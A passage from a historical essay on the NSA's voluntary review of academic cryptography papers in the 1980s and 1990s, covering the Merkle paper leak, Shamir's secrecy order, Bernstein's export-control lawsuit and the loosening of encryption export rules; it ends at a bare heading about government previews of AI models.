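But reading more proposals would have been of limited help, because a proposal describes work that nobody has done yet. Rivest could not have told the NSF about a cipher that he and his colleagues had not yet invented. A finished paper is much easier to judge, and the NSA's specialists would probably have recognised RSA immediately from a manuscript, so the RSA case does not show that the later review of papers would have missed it. The agency's problem was that it could not read the result until other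 people could read it too, when it was too late to influence the research.

The NSA also may not have lost overall by missing RSA. RSA made foreign communications harder to read, but it helped with the agency's other mission, protecting American communications. According to Johnson, the government's STU-III secure telephones later used it to exchange keys.

### What researchers gained and lost

Researchers gained some relief from legal conflict after the threats and secrecy orders of 1977 and 1978. Landau wrote that mathematicians had temporarily accommodated themselves to the situation, and the Office of Technology Assessment found that some participants considered the review reasonably satisfactory. In one case, the NSA helped lift a secrecy order on a patent application by Adi Shamir, one of the inventors of RSA, and Johnson records that Shamir thanked the agency.

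The government treated another field much more harshly. In 1982 the Defense Department forced the withdrawal of about 100 unclassified papers from a single meeting of the Society of Photo-Optical Engineers, according to the Office of Technology Assessment. By 1984, cryptographers had withdrawn three papers under the voluntary review. The comparison is rough because the fields were different, but cryptographers would have had reason to prefer requests they could refuse.

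The review was not the only reason for the calm. The NSA's legal power over papers was already weak before the review began. In September 1985 President Reagan directed in NSDD-189 that the results of fundamental research should remain unrestricted as far as possible. If national security required control over federally funded research at universities, the government was to classify it. But the directive left the export control laws in place, so some of the legal uncertainty that had troubled Hellman and his students remained.

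The other clear gain was the NSA's programme of unclassified research grants. Richard Atkinson of the NSF had proposed it to increase total support for cryptography and to settle which agency would fund which areas. The two agencies never held the meetings he had in mind, but they made one award jointly, and the NSA had funded four grants by the time Landau wrote. The grants helped the few people who received them but were hardly enough to support the whole field.

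The new money could also make researchers less independent. Corrigan-Gibbs argues that the NSA came to rely on research funding to influence cryptography outside the government. In 2012 the federal government still paid for 60 percent of American academic research and development. Funding agencies often don't have to explain why they rejected a proposal, so outsiders can't easily tell whether the NSA was involved. The number of papers the NSA challenged would not reflect any influence it had through funding.

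Most authors probably lost little time, because journals did not have to wait for the NSA's answer. The long delays on record, including Rivest's, came from disputes over federal grants.

Three authors lost a publication, at least for a time. The published counts do not show which papers these were or what the NSA feared, so nobody can weigh the value of the lost research against the secrets the agency may have protected.

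### Was there a chilling effect?

The larger fear was that researchers would avoid cryptography altogether. In June 1981 the NSF's advisory committee for mathematics and computer science opposed the Study Group's plan as a "direct and serious threat" to the foundation's mission to further basic research, according to The Christian Science Monitor's *A 'threat' to free research*.

The best early evidence does not show a decline in proposals. Landau found that cryptology proposals to the NSF had risen by 10 percent, the same growth as in other areas of theoretical computer science. She thought two years was probably too short to tell whether the restraints would chill research. Some harm is still possible, because public-key cryptography was new and exciting, and proposals might have risen by 20 percent without the NSA's involvement.

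In a 1981 report for NTIA, the Commerce Department's telecommunications office, Walling and colleagues found that companies, universities and civilian agencies were making progress in cryptography despite government restrictions. They criticised a policy that treated civilian cryptography and national security as necessarily in conflict. Their finding is useful evidence about the earlier restrictions, but it came too early to show the effects of the voluntary review.

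Davida was still critical of the NSA in 1989. He told Markoff that it had "bullied the academic community" and did not want research into cryptography. But he also said that the United States led the world in cryptographic research and had no products based on it. If he was right on both points, the agency had done more damage to industry than to academic work. The review of papers was probably not the main cause, because it did not stop anyone from selling a product. Export controls and secrecy orders on patents could affect businesses much more directly.

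Inman told Congress in 1980 that the NSA had sponsored 260 secrecy orders over the years and had rescinded 62 in one year. By 1987 few orders remained on cryptographic inventions, but the Office of Technology Assessment could not tell how much the possibility of an order discouraged inventors.

The same uncertainty applies to papers, because a mathematician who switches to another subject leaves no rejected manuscript to count. A survey of people who considered cryptography and decided against it might have detected such decisions, but the evidence from the 1980s is mainly critics' testimony and a few counts. This evidence makes a severe chill on academic research unlikely, since cryptographers kept applying for grants and sending papers to the NSA, but it can't rule out a smaller effect on individual researchers or particular topics.

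Johnson concluded that prepublication review was "less of a real than an imagined threat to First Amendment freedoms" because the reviewers had asked for very few changes, most of them easy to make. He wrote this in a secret history for the NSA, with access to its records but from its side of the dispute. He does not discuss the three withdrawn papers, and he writes as though the five-person advisory committee requested the changes, although the Study Group's plan gave that role to the NSA.

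His verdict is still broadly right about censorship in the legal sense, because the review let authors publish over the agency's objections. But refusing a request might have felt risky to the researchers who depended on federal grants or worked for companies that did business with the government. Markoff found that some cryptographers saw the arrangement as a threat to the free exchange of ideas, while others thought the government's concerns were relevant and the system workable.

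### What the NSA gained and lost

The NSA gained considerably from voluntary review. It had failed to obtain legal powers, but the arrangement gave it access that it could not have demanded by law. By 1984 its requests had led to changes in six papers and the withdrawal of three others, without a court case or a new law. In 1989 the NSF and many universities and corporate research departments were still cooperating with it.

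Inman also learned from the talks that led to the review why academics were interested in codes. Their interest had puzzled him when he became director in 1977. As he later told Corrigan-Gibbs, governments bought most of the cryptographic equipment, and the only other early customers were drug dealers. Researchers in California explained that companies were connecting computers to communication lines and would need ciphers that the government was not going to provide. The NSA was not yet paying attention to that problem.

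The NSA's losses are harder to identify, because it had never securely held most of the powers it wanted. It did accept a system that a determined author could ignore, and it had to argue its case in public, where it was at a disadvantage. Hellman recalled that "the press was all on our side" once the dispute concerned the freedom to publish. Corrigan-Gibbs argues that the agency then turned to research grants and national cipher standards, over which it had much more control. But it had already used both before the review existed, as with the Data Encryption Standard and Rivest's grant application.

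### Second thoughts

By 2014 Inman no longer thought that protecting the NSA's codebreaking should have been the main concern. He told Corrigan-Gibbs that the new ciphers had spread slowly because they lacked buyers outside governments. Hellman added that even people who used strong ciphers often chose bad keys or made other mistakes that let an intelligence agency read their messages.

This weakens the case that the review prevented a disaster. Researchers had already published the basic ideas of public-key cryptography before the review began, and the NSA let the great majority of submitted papers through. Inman said the damage was smaller than he had feared mainly because of slow adoption, which had little to do with withholding papers. He could not rule out that one of the nine challenged papers mattered a great deal. He had also left the NSA by April 1982, before it received most of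 the papers in the 1984 count.

Corrigan-Gibbs asked Inman whether he would make the same decisions again. Inman said he would instead have wanted to know how quickly the researchers could produce systems to protect companies' information as well as the government's. He cited the theft of parts of the F-35 fighter jet's designs as an example of the harm that weak security outside the government could do. Hellman had made much the same argument to Stanford's lawyer in the 1970s.

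Hellman was right about the need for commercial ciphers, but he had regrets too. He said that during the dispute he had listened to his ego instead of trying to understand both sides. He realised this after watching *The Day After Trinity*, a documentary in which Manhattan Project scientists tried to explain why they had kept working on the atomic bomb after Germany's defeat. Hellman thought they had decided what they wanted to do and then found reasons for it. He said he would still have done most of what he did, but he vowed never to make a decision that way again.

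His experience points to a weakness in voluntary review, which left the final decision to the person with the most to gain from publishing. Steven Aftergood, an expert on government secrecy at the Federation of American Scientists, told Corrigan-Gibbs that a researcher with a breakthrough is never neutral, because he wants people to know about it. The NSA was not neutral either. Aftergood thought good decisions required restraint from researchers and some trust between them and the government, but that this trust was often missing.

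## What happened when the NSA asked for a paper to be withheld?

In 1989 Xerox withheld a paper on fast encryption by Ralph Merkle, who worked at its Palo Alto Research Center. Xerox said the NSA had asked it not to publish. That July a computer consultant who had obtained a copy sent the full text to more than 8,000 sites around the world. As a student in 1977, Merkle had stood on stage at Cornell while Hellman presented Merkle's work for him.

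### Encryption without special hardware

Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" dealt with the slowness of the Data Encryption Standard (DES) in software. IBM had designed DES for special chips, which most computers did not have. Those computers could run DES in software, but Merkle estimated that this was 5 to 10 times slower than an equally secure cipher designed for software. Companies that sold encryption programs for personal computers usually offered their own faster cipher alongside DES, and some of these ciphers were less secure.

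Merkle proposed two new ciphers, Khufu for large amounts of data and Khafre for small amounts. He also proposed Snefru, a function that reduced a long file to a short "fingerprint". A recipient could use the fingerprint to check whether anyone had altered the file, but Snefru did not hide the file's contents.

Khufu, Merkle's encryption method, takes 64 bits of a message at a time and splits them into two halves. The last eight bits of the left half pick out one of 256 entries in a table. The computer combines that entry with the right half, rotates the left half to bring up eight new bits, and swaps the halves. It repeats this 16 times or more. The computer generates the tables from the user's key, so an eavesdropper doesn't know what they contain. An ordinary processor can do each step very quickly. On a Sun workstation, Khufu encrypted 4 to 8 million bits a second, or a one-megabyte file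 in one or two seconds. Its key could be up to 512 bits long, compared with 56 for DES.

The NSA never publicly explained its concern about the paper, but the speed of the encryption is a likely reason. The government could refuse an export licence for an encryption machine, but anyone with a copy of Merkle's paper could write the encryption program. Merkle expected software encryption to "reduce the cost and increase the availability of cryptographic protection." That would help American banks and companies, but also the foreign users whose messages the NSA wanted to read.

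Markoff pointed to another possible reason. Khufu uses tables called S-boxes, as DES did, and the NSA had restricted information about how the DES tables were designed. Merkle wanted designers to choose such tables at random by a published procedure, so that nobody would have to wonder whether they hid a trap door.

### From Xerox to 8,000 sites

Early in 1989, with Xerox's permission, Merkle gave a draft to several colleagues for comment. Xerox also showed the paper to government officials. Xerox executives said that the NSA reviewed the paper and told the company it would prefer that the paper not be published. Xerox then put off publication.

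One of Merkle's reviewers, concerned that the NSA had restricted the paper, passed a copy to John Gilmore, a consultant in San Francisco. On July 13 Gilmore (1989) announced the paper in *Merkle's "A Software Encryption Function" now published and available*, a post to sci.crypt, a cryptography discussion group on the Usenet computer network. About 20 minutes later he posted the whole text.

Gilmore had planned for the arms export rules, which exempted published information. He said he had distributed copies and would sell one to anyone who sent him $10. He argued that the paper was therefore published and that he could legally send it abroad. The argument was reasonable, given the State Department's 1980 announcement, and Markoff reported that Gilmore could not face criminal charges.

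Merkle replied the same day in Gilmore's thread. He found the posting "rather embarrassing" and said he fully supported Xerox's decision to defer publishing part of his work. He also asked readers not to distribute the draft any further, but it was too late for the request to have much effect.

Some other readers were angry with Gilmore too. Dennis Ritchie, one of the creators of the Unix operating system, was disheartened that people were discussing the NSA instead of the injury to Merkle. Steven Bellovin, a computer security researcher, pointed out that the copyright probably belonged to Xerox and that Gilmore had no right to distribute the paper. Xerox might have had grounds to sue, but an official said it would not.

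The NSA's request had made the leak more likely, because it alarmed the reviewer and Gilmore wanted to protest against it. Any one reader can also release a draft. If five people have copies and each has a one in ten chance of passing theirs on, there is a 41 percent chance that at least one will.

### What Xerox, Merkle and the NSA disputed

The NSA's spokeswoman, Cynthia Beck, said the agency had no record of reviewing the paper, while Xerox insisted that the agency had asked it not to publish. The NSA probably did make the request, since Xerox had no obvious reason to invent one and a missing record is weaker evidence than a denial. Merkle wrote that the NSA had never suggested that publication would have an adverse effect on Xerox, which contradicts the story of a threat but is consistent with a request.

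Gilmore was the source of the claim that the NSA had threatened Xerox. He wrote in his posting that a division of Xerox sold a lot to the agency, which had threatened to take its business elsewhere. A few weeks later he told Markoff only that, according to people close to Xerox, the company feared for its business with the agency. William Spencer, Xerox's vice president for research, denied even that, saying it was a business decision that "had nothing to do with N.S.A. pressure."

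Doug Gwyn, another reader of sci.crypt, suggested that companies sometimes give in before anyone pressures them, because they imagine how the government will react. That would reconcile Merkle's statement with Gilmore's milder version, though not with Spencer's. Xerox also had a commercial reason to wait, because it was interested in patenting the ciphers. It received a patent in March 1991. As Bellovin noted in another message, American law allowed inventors to apply for a patent up to a year after publication, but most other countries did not.

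The sources also disagree about how the paper reached the NSA. Xerox said it had shown the paper to officials while seeking a licence to export a computer program. Beck responded by describing the voluntary programme, and some later accounts say that Xerox submitted the paper under it. Some evidence from before the dispute supports Xerox's version. On June 28 Gilmore (1989), in *Ralph Merkle's new cryptosystems*, passed on a rumour that Snefru was approved for use in the United States and that export approval was pending. The rumour was at least partly garbled, since Americans did not need approval to use a cipher domestically, but it suggests that Xerox had applied for an export licence.

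If so, the NSA had much more influence than it did under voluntary review, because its evaluation of the licence application could hinder Xerox's plans to sell a product abroad. The agency would not have needed to mention this when it asked Xerox to withhold the paper.

The Study Group's plan relied on authors being free to refuse, but here the decision belonged to Merkle's employer, Xerox, which had more to lose than he did. A professor could refuse a request and still send the paper to a journal, while Merkle needed Xerox's permission. The evidence doesn't establish that Xerox gave in to protect its government business, but it shows that a request could influence a contractor without any threat. Merkle's public support for Xerox is also harder to interpret because it employed him.

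### What became of the ciphers

Merkle presented the work at the CRYPTO conference in August 1990, 13 months after the leak. *Fast Software Encryption Functions* (Merkle, 1991), the version in the proceedings, is nearly the same as the draft. By then Xerox was offering the program code for Snefru to anyone who could connect to its server.

Merkle did add a rough check on how many rounds Khufu needed. In DES, it takes 5 rounds before every bit of the message and key affects every bit of the result. DES runs for 16 rounds, giving it a "safety factor" of 16/5, or 3.2. Khufu takes 9 rounds to do the same, so 16 rounds give a factor of only 1.8 and 32 rounds give 3.6. Merkle warned that a large factor did not guarantee security.

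In June 1990, Bernstein (1990) posted *snuffle, a very simple Snefru-based encryption package*, a program that used Snefru to encrypt messages, and marked it for distribution in the United States only. Gilmore had mentioned an announcement that the NSA would soon allow exports of ciphers of any strength for authentication, meaning for checking messages rather than hiding them. Bernstein's program showed how hard it would be to allow one use while restricting the other, because it turned Snefru, a function for checking files, into a cipher.

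Merkle had advised people to wait a year or two after publication before relying on his designs, so that other cryptographers could look for weaknesses. In 1991 Eli Biham and Adi Shamir broke the original Snefru and a 16-round version of Khafre. Their attack on Khafre involved choosing 1,500 blocks of text and studying how the cipher encrypted them. Khufu held up better. A 1994 attack on its 16-round version needed about 9 trillion chosen blocks, which was hardly practical, but in 1999 David Wagner found one that needed only about 260,000 requests to encrypt or decrypt a block.

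The NSA may still have been right to worry in 1989 despite these results. A cipher with undiscovered flaws can still defeat an eavesdropper, and one that academics can break under ideal conditions may be hard to break in practice. Joe Keane, who read the leaked draft, liked it but saw nothing new enough to keep secret. The NSA's concern may instead have been that a fast version of familiar ideas could spread widely. Nobody has shown which foreign users, if any, adopted Khufu, so the harm from the leak is unknown.

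### The secrecy order on Shamir's invention

Shamir had already faced an attempt to suppress research by compulsion. In 1986, at the Weizmann Institute in Israel, he and his students Amos Fiat and Uriel Feige developed a way to prove one's identity without revealing a password. It was about a hundred times faster than methods based on RSA and could run on the small chip in a smart card.

The idea is easiest to see in a simplified form with small numbers. Everyone knows the number 77, the product of two primes. Alice chooses a secret number, 10, squares it, divides by 77 and publishes the remainder, 23. To prove that she knows the secret, she picks a random number, say 6, and sends its square, 36. The checker then asks for one of two things:

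- **The random number.** Alice sends 6, and the checker confirms that its square is 36.
- **The random number times the secret.** Alice sends 60. Its square leaves a remainder of 58 when divided by 77, and so does 36 × 23.

An impostor can prepare for either question but not both, so she has a 50% chance of being caught in each round. Her chance of getting through 20 rounds is about one in a million. Alice picks a new random number each time, so her answers do not reveal the secret. Anyone could work out the secret from 23 when the product is as small as 77, but with a large enough product, doing so is as hard as finding the two primes.

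The three applied for an American patent on July 9, 1986. According to Landau, in *Zero Knowledge and the Department of Defense*, the application mentioned "potential military applications", so the Patent Office had to send it to the defence agencies. On January 6, 1987, three days before its six-month deadline, the office imposed a secrecy order at the request of the US Army. The order carried the same penalties as Davida's. The inventors had to warn every American who knew about the work and give the Patent Office the names of all the foreigners who did.

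In the summer of 1986, the researchers had lectured on the work in Israel, Europe and the United States, including at the International Congress of Mathematicians in Berkeley and, a week later, at the CRYPTO conference in Santa Barbara. The Weizmann Institute was also mailing out a summary on request. *Closing the Barn Door, American Style* (Outerbridge, 1987) reproduces one of the institute's cover letters, dated August 20, 1986, and recommends that readers send for a copy of the summary as a collector's item.

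The order could not retrieve those copies or undo the lectures that foreigners had already heard. Israelis had done the work in Israel with Israeli money, and the United States had little leverage over them beyond the patent they wanted. The people it could control were mostly Americans. Shamir was due to speak at a computer science conference in New York in May 1987, and he had to tell the organisers to destroy their copies of his paper. If the order had stayed in force, American researchers could have gone to prison for sharing a result that their colleagues abroad could discuss freely.

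The organisers told other researchers. Several scientists and a *New York Times* reporter called the NSA. Within two days the government withdrew the order, officially because the inventors were not American citizens. Landau does not give the exact date. Shamir did not receive official notice for another month and a half, and an Associated Press story of February 25, which Outerbridge reposted, did not mention any withdrawal. The patent came out in May 1988, according to *The Patents That Built The Security of The Internet* (2020).

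The NSA refused to comment on its role, but Shamir told some 300 people at the New York conference that "the NSA guys" had been extremely helpful behind the scenes. Landau thought the government would probably have withdrawn the order anyway. She also thought the NSA had a good reason to help, because researchers had by then sent it more than 500 papers and a fight over Shamir's work could have put that cooperation at risk.

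### The missing record

Landau could work out how the Army's mistake happened because the secrecy order was a formal document with a date and a known legal basis. Shamir could show the order to the conference organisers, and people who knew the facts could then challenge it. In Merkle's case, Markoff had only conflicting statements from Xerox, Gilmore and the NSA. He could not establish who at the agency had made the request, whether it covered the whole paper or only the part about S-boxes, or what reason Xerox was given.

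The lack of a written record also hurt the NSA. If it had asked for only a small change or a short delay, it had no document to show that. Xerox likewise had no document to answer the claim that it had given in to a threat.

If Xerox's request came through export licensing, it may be missing from the NSA's figures for voluntary review, including the 93 percent approval rate. By 1988 the agency had stopped giving Landau exact numbers and said only that it had asked for changes in "a small number" of papers. She knew of at least one researcher who had not published some work because of an NSA request.

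If the request had been in writing, Xerox could also have taken it to the Study Group's advisory committee. There is no sign that anyone asked the committee to look at Merkle's paper.

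## Why did voluntary review fade?

Nobody seems to have announced an end to voluntary review. Observers still described it as running in the mid-1990s, but by then the NSA and private cryptographers were mainly fighting over products, government standards and export licences rather than research papers.

### A two-year trial with no end date

The Study Group had recommended a two-year trial. *Codes, Keys and Conflicts* (Landau, Kent and colleagues, 1994) reported that it was still going on about ten years after it should have finished. The report came from a panel of the Association for Computing Machinery, which was in a good position to know because one member, Clinton Brooks, was an assistant to the NSA's director. It added that the NSA had made few requests and that academics had not felt imposed upon.

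The National Research Council's *Cryptography's Role in Securing the Information Society* (1996) also described the review as still in effect. But it cited only the 1994 report, so it is weak evidence that the review was still active in 1996. No later account describes the review as active.

Neither report gave a number of papers, and a standing invitation can remain "in effect" for years after people stop accepting it. The last known count is Landau's figure of more than 500 papers by about 1987, up from roughly 200 in 1984. That is about 100 new papers a year, compared with about 77 a year between 1982 and 1984, so submissions were probably still growing when the counts stopped. They may have dwindled at any time after that, or the NSA may have quietly stopped asking for them.

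The NSA still has a prepublication office, but it does a different job, which is to keep official secrets out of print. According to NSA's *Prepublication Review*, a page of instructions for authors, the duty to submit work applies to the agency's employees, military personnel assigned to it, consultants, contractors and holders of its grants. They sign an agreement that binds them for life. The office takes up to 30 business days and accepts only finished texts, which can be anything from research papers to spy novels, résumés and obituaries. A professor with an NSA grant might have to submit some work, but the page describes no way for an outside researcher to get an opinion on a new cipher.

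NSA's 2008 instructions, *Why a pre-publication review?*, also covered only past and present affiliates. Another part of the agency could have been handling outsiders' papers, but the simplest explanation is that the voluntary programme had ended or become negligible by then. If so, the decline happened between 1987 and 2008. The evidence below about the agency's activities in the early 1990s makes the first half of that period more likely.

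### Did researchers refuse to take part?

Some early critics thought the review had failed almost immediately. In his 1982 book, James Bamford wrote that researchers had "all but officially ignored" the Study Group's proposal, and in 1984 Pierce repeated this as true "to date". Pierce also cited a November 1982 press report that a subcommittee of the American Association of University Professors had protested against the review and other government restrictions.

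However, Bamford was writing when the trial had barely begun. The NSA did not explain its procedures in writing until April 1982. Pierce could draw on two more years of experience, but his only source for the low participation was the same page of Bamford's book. He also had a reason to emphasise the failure, because he was arguing for a law to make a limited form of review compulsory.

Bamford's account doesn't fit the counts. Wallerstein reported about 46 papers by 1982, and that number had more than quadrupled by the year Pierce's article appeared. In 1989, Markoff still found many universities and companies cooperating. Bamford may have been right about the first months, when most authors could easily have ignored the invitation or never heard of it. But refusal at the start can't explain why the programme faded after several years of growth. Researchers might have lost patience later,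 in the 1990s, but the 1994 panel found that their fears had eased.

### More papers, and more of them from abroad

By 1992 a single conference could attract about as many papers as the whole field had produced in a year in the early 1980s. An NSA employee who attended Eurocrypt '92, a cryptography conference in Hungary, reviewed it in the agency's internal magazine, *Cryptolog* (1994). The conference received 88 submissions, only 14 of them from the United States. A preliminary list of 240 participants included 30 Americans and 42 people from Germany.

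If all the American authors and none of the foreign ones had sent their papers to the NSA, the agency would have had an early look at 16 percent of the submissions. If it had persuaded an American to withhold a result, someone who had submitted one of the other 74 papers might have been working on the same problem. The American share of the whole field was probably higher than 16 percent, because a European conference attracts Europeans. Even so, the figures show that an arrangement between the NSA and American universities could not cover a large part of the research community.

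This growth abroad made each request less useful, but the review was still workable. An agency with so many mathematicians could have handled a few hundred papers a year, and foreign authors were free to submit theirs. The growth is therefore a good reason for the NSA to have cared less about the review, but the agency does not give it as the reason in any document.

### Did computer networks make review pointless?

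When Gilmore sent Merkle's paper to more than 8,000 sites in 1989, he showed that one person with a copy needed only an afternoon to defeat a request not to publish. Networks also threatened the review by making publication faster. The Study Group's plan let the NSA read a paper while a journal's referees were considering it, which usually takes months. An author who posted a paper online as soon as it was finished would leave the agency no time to respond.

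But cryptographers could already spread their results without a network. The inventors of RSA had sent theirs out by post, and networks made this faster and cheaper. There is also no count of how many cryptographers in the early 1990s posted papers online before journals accepted them, so the case for networks as a cause depends heavily on Merkle's paper.

Networks made a much bigger difference to software than to papers. Someone who read a paper on encryption still had to write a program to encrypt anything, but someone who downloaded a program could use it immediately. For an agency worried about foreigners using strong ciphers, a program on a network was a more urgent problem than another article.

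### Did the NSA lose interest in academic work?

The NSA's reviewer of Eurocrypt '92 wrote that there was "almost nothing at Eurocrypt to interest us (this is good news!)". Nobody had proposed a new cipher or found a new way to break an old one, and the reviewer could not see "how things could have been any better for our purposes." The reviewer thought the academics' work was often good but remarkably far from what the agency cared about.

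If the NSA's leaders thought the same, they had little reason to keep asking for papers. But the magazine carried a disclaimer that its articles did not represent the agency's official views, and this reviewer had strong prejudices. The reviewer disliked theoretical work, admitted to not understanding some of the talks, and took something else to read during the session on zero-knowledge proofs, the field behind Shamir's method of proving one's identity. The NSA had also once failed to see the importance of Rivest's grant proposal, so the reviewer's judgement does not prove that the papers were harmless.

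Another article in the same issue, however, shows that the NSA was still very interested in academics. It described a summer programme that brought talented mathematics students to the agency to work on its hardest problems. The programme started with eight students in 1990 and took 17 new ones in 1993. Its organisers were concerned about the "ever-increasing mathematical sophistication" of cryptographers outside the agency, and wanted "deep roots within the academic mathematics community" and a network of consultants there. The NSA may have found that it gained more from academics' help than from reading their papers in advance.

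The reviewer's favorite part of Eurocrypt was a panel on whether a proposed American government standard could contain a hidden weakness. The reviewer called setting universal standards one of the most critical issues facing cryptographers and the NSA.

### From papers to products

The NSA had good reason to concentrate on standards. Persuading an author to change a paper affected only that paper, while a federal standard determined which ciphers companies had to build into equipment for the government, and other buyers often adopted the same ciphers. The Data Encryption Standard had spread widely by 1986, when the agency had certified more than 400 products that used it, according to the National Research Council.

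Congress tried to limit the NSA's power over standards in the Computer Security Act of 1987. The act put the National Bureau of Standards, soon renamed the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), in charge of standards for unclassified government computers. The House report on the act, which Landau and colleagues quote, criticized the NSA for trying to stop or control academic cryptography through funding, "pre-publication reviews or other methods." But the act did not address voluntary review.

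In 1989 NIST and the NSA set up a working group with three members from each agency. *Under the Radar* (Landau, 2014) uses the group's minutes to describe their dispute over a standard for digital signatures, which let the recipient of a message check who sent it. NIST's candidate was RSA. The NSA objected because RSA can also hide the contents of messages, so making it the standard for signatures would help to spread its use for encryption. After 18 meetings in 13 months, NIST's staff complained: "We're not getting anywhere; these issues aren't technical, they're policy." The NSA eventually supplied a method designed only for signatures, and the government adopted a version of it in May 1994.

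In April 1993 the White House announced an even more ambitious NSA proposal, the Clipper chip, which would encrypt telephone calls with a secret NSA cipher. Two government agencies would each hold part of every chip's key, so that police with a court order could listen. Almost all of the 320 public comments were hostile, but the government made Clipper a voluntary standard anyway. The FBI bought 9,000 Clipper telephones to start the market, but other customers bought fewer than 8,000.

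The NSA's description of its own work fits this change. *The NSA Papers* (Abernathy, June 1992) contains the agency's written answers to 14 questions that Abernathy had sent as a reporter for the *Houston Chronicle*. The answers dealt with standards, exports and negotiations with software companies. On academic and other outside research, the agency wrote only that it stayed "abreast of activities in public cryptography," and it did not mention the review of papers. This omission is weak evidence on its own, because Abernathy chose the questions and did not ask about papers. But the NSA also answered "None" when he asked what else it would like to discuss.

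Commercial demand drove much of this. By 1991 Apple, IBM, Microsoft and several other large companies had bought RSA's digital signature technology. In 1992 AT&T announced an encrypted telephone that used the Data Encryption Standard, and the government proposed Clipper partly to prevent a mass market in telephones it could not wiretap. Inman later said that slow adoption had limited the harm from the discoveries of the 1970s. That protection was disappearing once large companies were ready to put those discoveries into ordinary products, and withholding new papers could not slow their use.

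The timing suggests that commercial demand is only part of the explanation. Landau dates the real boom to the mid-1990s, when people began making payments over the internet, but the NSA had moved its attention to standards several years earlier. Demand also gave professors no reason to stop sending in their papers. It affected the review indirectly, by changing which decisions mattered most to the agency.

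### What the 1985 directive changed

The law was also moving away from controlling papers. In 1982 the National Academies, in the review for which Wallerstein wrote his study, concluded that seeking security through secrecy would chill science and eventually weaken the country. In September 1985 President Reagan issued NSDD-189, a directive covering basic and applied research whose results scientists ordinarily publish and share widely. When such research was federally funded, the government could restrict unclassified results only where a statute allowed it. Agencies were supposed to decide whether to classify a project before they awarded the grant.

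That policy made a secrecy clause like the one in Adleman's grant much harder to justify. The NSA could still make voluntary requests, because an author who agreed to one was under no government restriction. The directive also didn't protect privately funded work. Researchers sent the NSA about 300 papers between 1984 and 1987, so the directive caused no obvious collapse in the review. It mainly made it harder for the government to turn voluntary review of university research into a requirement.

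### Bernstein's lawsuit

The export rules remained the strongest legal threat to publication, and Daniel Bernstein challenged them. As a student at Berkeley, he wanted to publish a paper about Snuffle, his encryption program based on Merkle's Snefru, along with its source code and instructions in English for writing the program. Source code is the version of a program that people write and read, before a computer translates it into instructions it can run.

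Bernstein asked the State Department whether he needed a licence. It replied that Snuffle was a munition and that he needed one for all three items, including the paper. He sued in February 1995. That June the department told him that the rules restricted the source code and the instructions but not the paper. The paper was the only one of the three that resembled what researchers used to send to the NSA.

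The case then went through a long series of rulings, which the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Bernstein v. U.S. Department of Justice* sets out:

- In April 1996, Judge Marilyn Hall Patel refused to dismiss the case and held that source code is speech under the First Amendment.
- In December 1996, she held that the arms export rules were an unconstitutional prior restraint because they lacked adequate procedural safeguards.
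- In August 1997, she reached the same conclusion about new rules from the Commerce Department, which had just taken over the licensing of civilian encryption. She ordered the government not to enforce them against Bernstein or anyone who wanted to use or publish his program, but then suspended the order while the government appealed.
- In May 1999, a panel of the Ninth Circuit appeals court upheld her decision by two votes to one.

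Writing for the panel in *Bernstein v. USDOJ*, Judge Fletcher (1999) reasoned that programmers use source code to express ideas to each other, so making them get a licence before exporting it burdened scientific expression. Officials could refuse a licence whenever they thought an export conflicted with national security or foreign policy, which gave them almost unlimited discretion. They had 90 days to decide or refer the application to the president, who had no deadline, and applicants could not appeal to a court. The Justice Department had found similar faults in the arms export rules in its 1978 opinion.

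The rules also treated the same text differently depending on its form. Anyone could export a printed book containing encryption source code, but exporting the same code on a floppy disk required a licence. The government reserved the right to control printed code that was easy to scan. In dissent, Judge Thomas Nelson thought source code was mainly a means of controlling a computer, and that the majority had been wrong to treat it as speech in this case.

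Bernstein's victory lasted less than five months. On September 30, 1999, the court's judges voted to rehear the case with a larger panel, and Chief Judge Hug (1999), in *Bernstein v. United States Department of Justice*, withdrew the earlier opinion. The government loosened its rules before the rehearing, and in April 2000 the court sent the case back to Patel. Bernstein argued that the new rules were still too strict. At a hearing in 2002, a government lawyer said officials did not want researchers at conferences to e-mail them about every change to an algorithm. Patel dismissed the case in 2003 because Bernstein lacked standing, meaning he had not shown that the rules threatened him enough to justify a lawsuit.

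No appeals court ruling in Bernstein's favour survived. In April 2000 another appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, held that the First Amendment protects source code, in a case brought by the law professor Peter Junger. That ruling was binding only in the court's own region, and it did not settle how much control over exports the government could keep.

### The export rules give way

In the mid-1990s, American companies generally needed an arms export licence to sell encryption abroad if its keys were longer than 40 bits. According to Landau, a personal computer could try every 40-bit key in about a month. The Data Encryption Standard, with its 56-bit key, had 65,536 times as many possible keys. Companies disliked making a strong version for Americans and a weak one for everyone else, so the export rules also kept strong encryption out of many products sold in the United States.

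The government loosened its export controls on encryption in stages. When it moved control of civilian encryption exports to the Commerce Department in late 1996, it let companies export products with 56-bit keys if they promised to build in a way for the authorities to recover keys. It dropped that condition in 1998, the year a machine costing less than $250,000 found a 56-bit key by trying possible keys one after another. In January 2000 it let companies sell encryption with keys of any length to most foreign customers after a single technical review. People who put encryption source code online for anyone to use no longer needed a licence, but they had to send the government a copy or the web address when they published it.

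That last rule somewhat resembles the Study Group's plan. Under both, the government received a copy at about the time of publication and could not forbid publication. But the later rule made notice compulsory, applied to programs, and provided no committee to discuss changes.

Bernstein's early victories probably put some pressure on the government, which changed its rules twice while he was winning. But companies were lobbying for the same changes, and Congress was considering bills that would have gone further. Landau writes that the NSA preferred new regulations, which the administration could control, to a law. The agency was also starting to rely more on breaking into foreign computers, because stronger ciphers and fibre-optic cables had made messages harder to intercept and read. Encryption is less of an obstacle to this method, since a spy can copy a message before the sender encrypts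 it.

### Which causes have the best evidence?

The shift from papers to products is the best-supported explanation. The working group's minutes, the Clipper proposal and the NSA's answers to Abernathy all date from 1989 to 1993, when the review was probably losing its importance. They show directly what the agency was working on, although none mentions a decision to neglect the review.

The growth of research abroad ranks next. The Eurocrypt figures show how little research an American arrangement could cover, but they describe only one conference, and the effect of foreign research on the NSA's thinking is an inference. Commercial demand itself is at least as well documented, but it ranks lower because it affected the review only by making products and standards more important, and because the biggest increase came late.

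The evidence that the NSA lost interest in academic papers is weaker still, since it depends mainly on one reviewer who disliked much of the field. The explanation that computer networks undermined review is supported by one striking example and no figures. The changes in the law are easy to document, but their timing matches the decline poorly: submissions kept coming after the 1985 directive, and the first ruling for Bernstein came two years after the last first-hand report that the review was still running. Mass refusal by researchers has the least support, because the only counts from the period when it was supposedly happening show submissions rising.

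## How does the US government see AI models before release?

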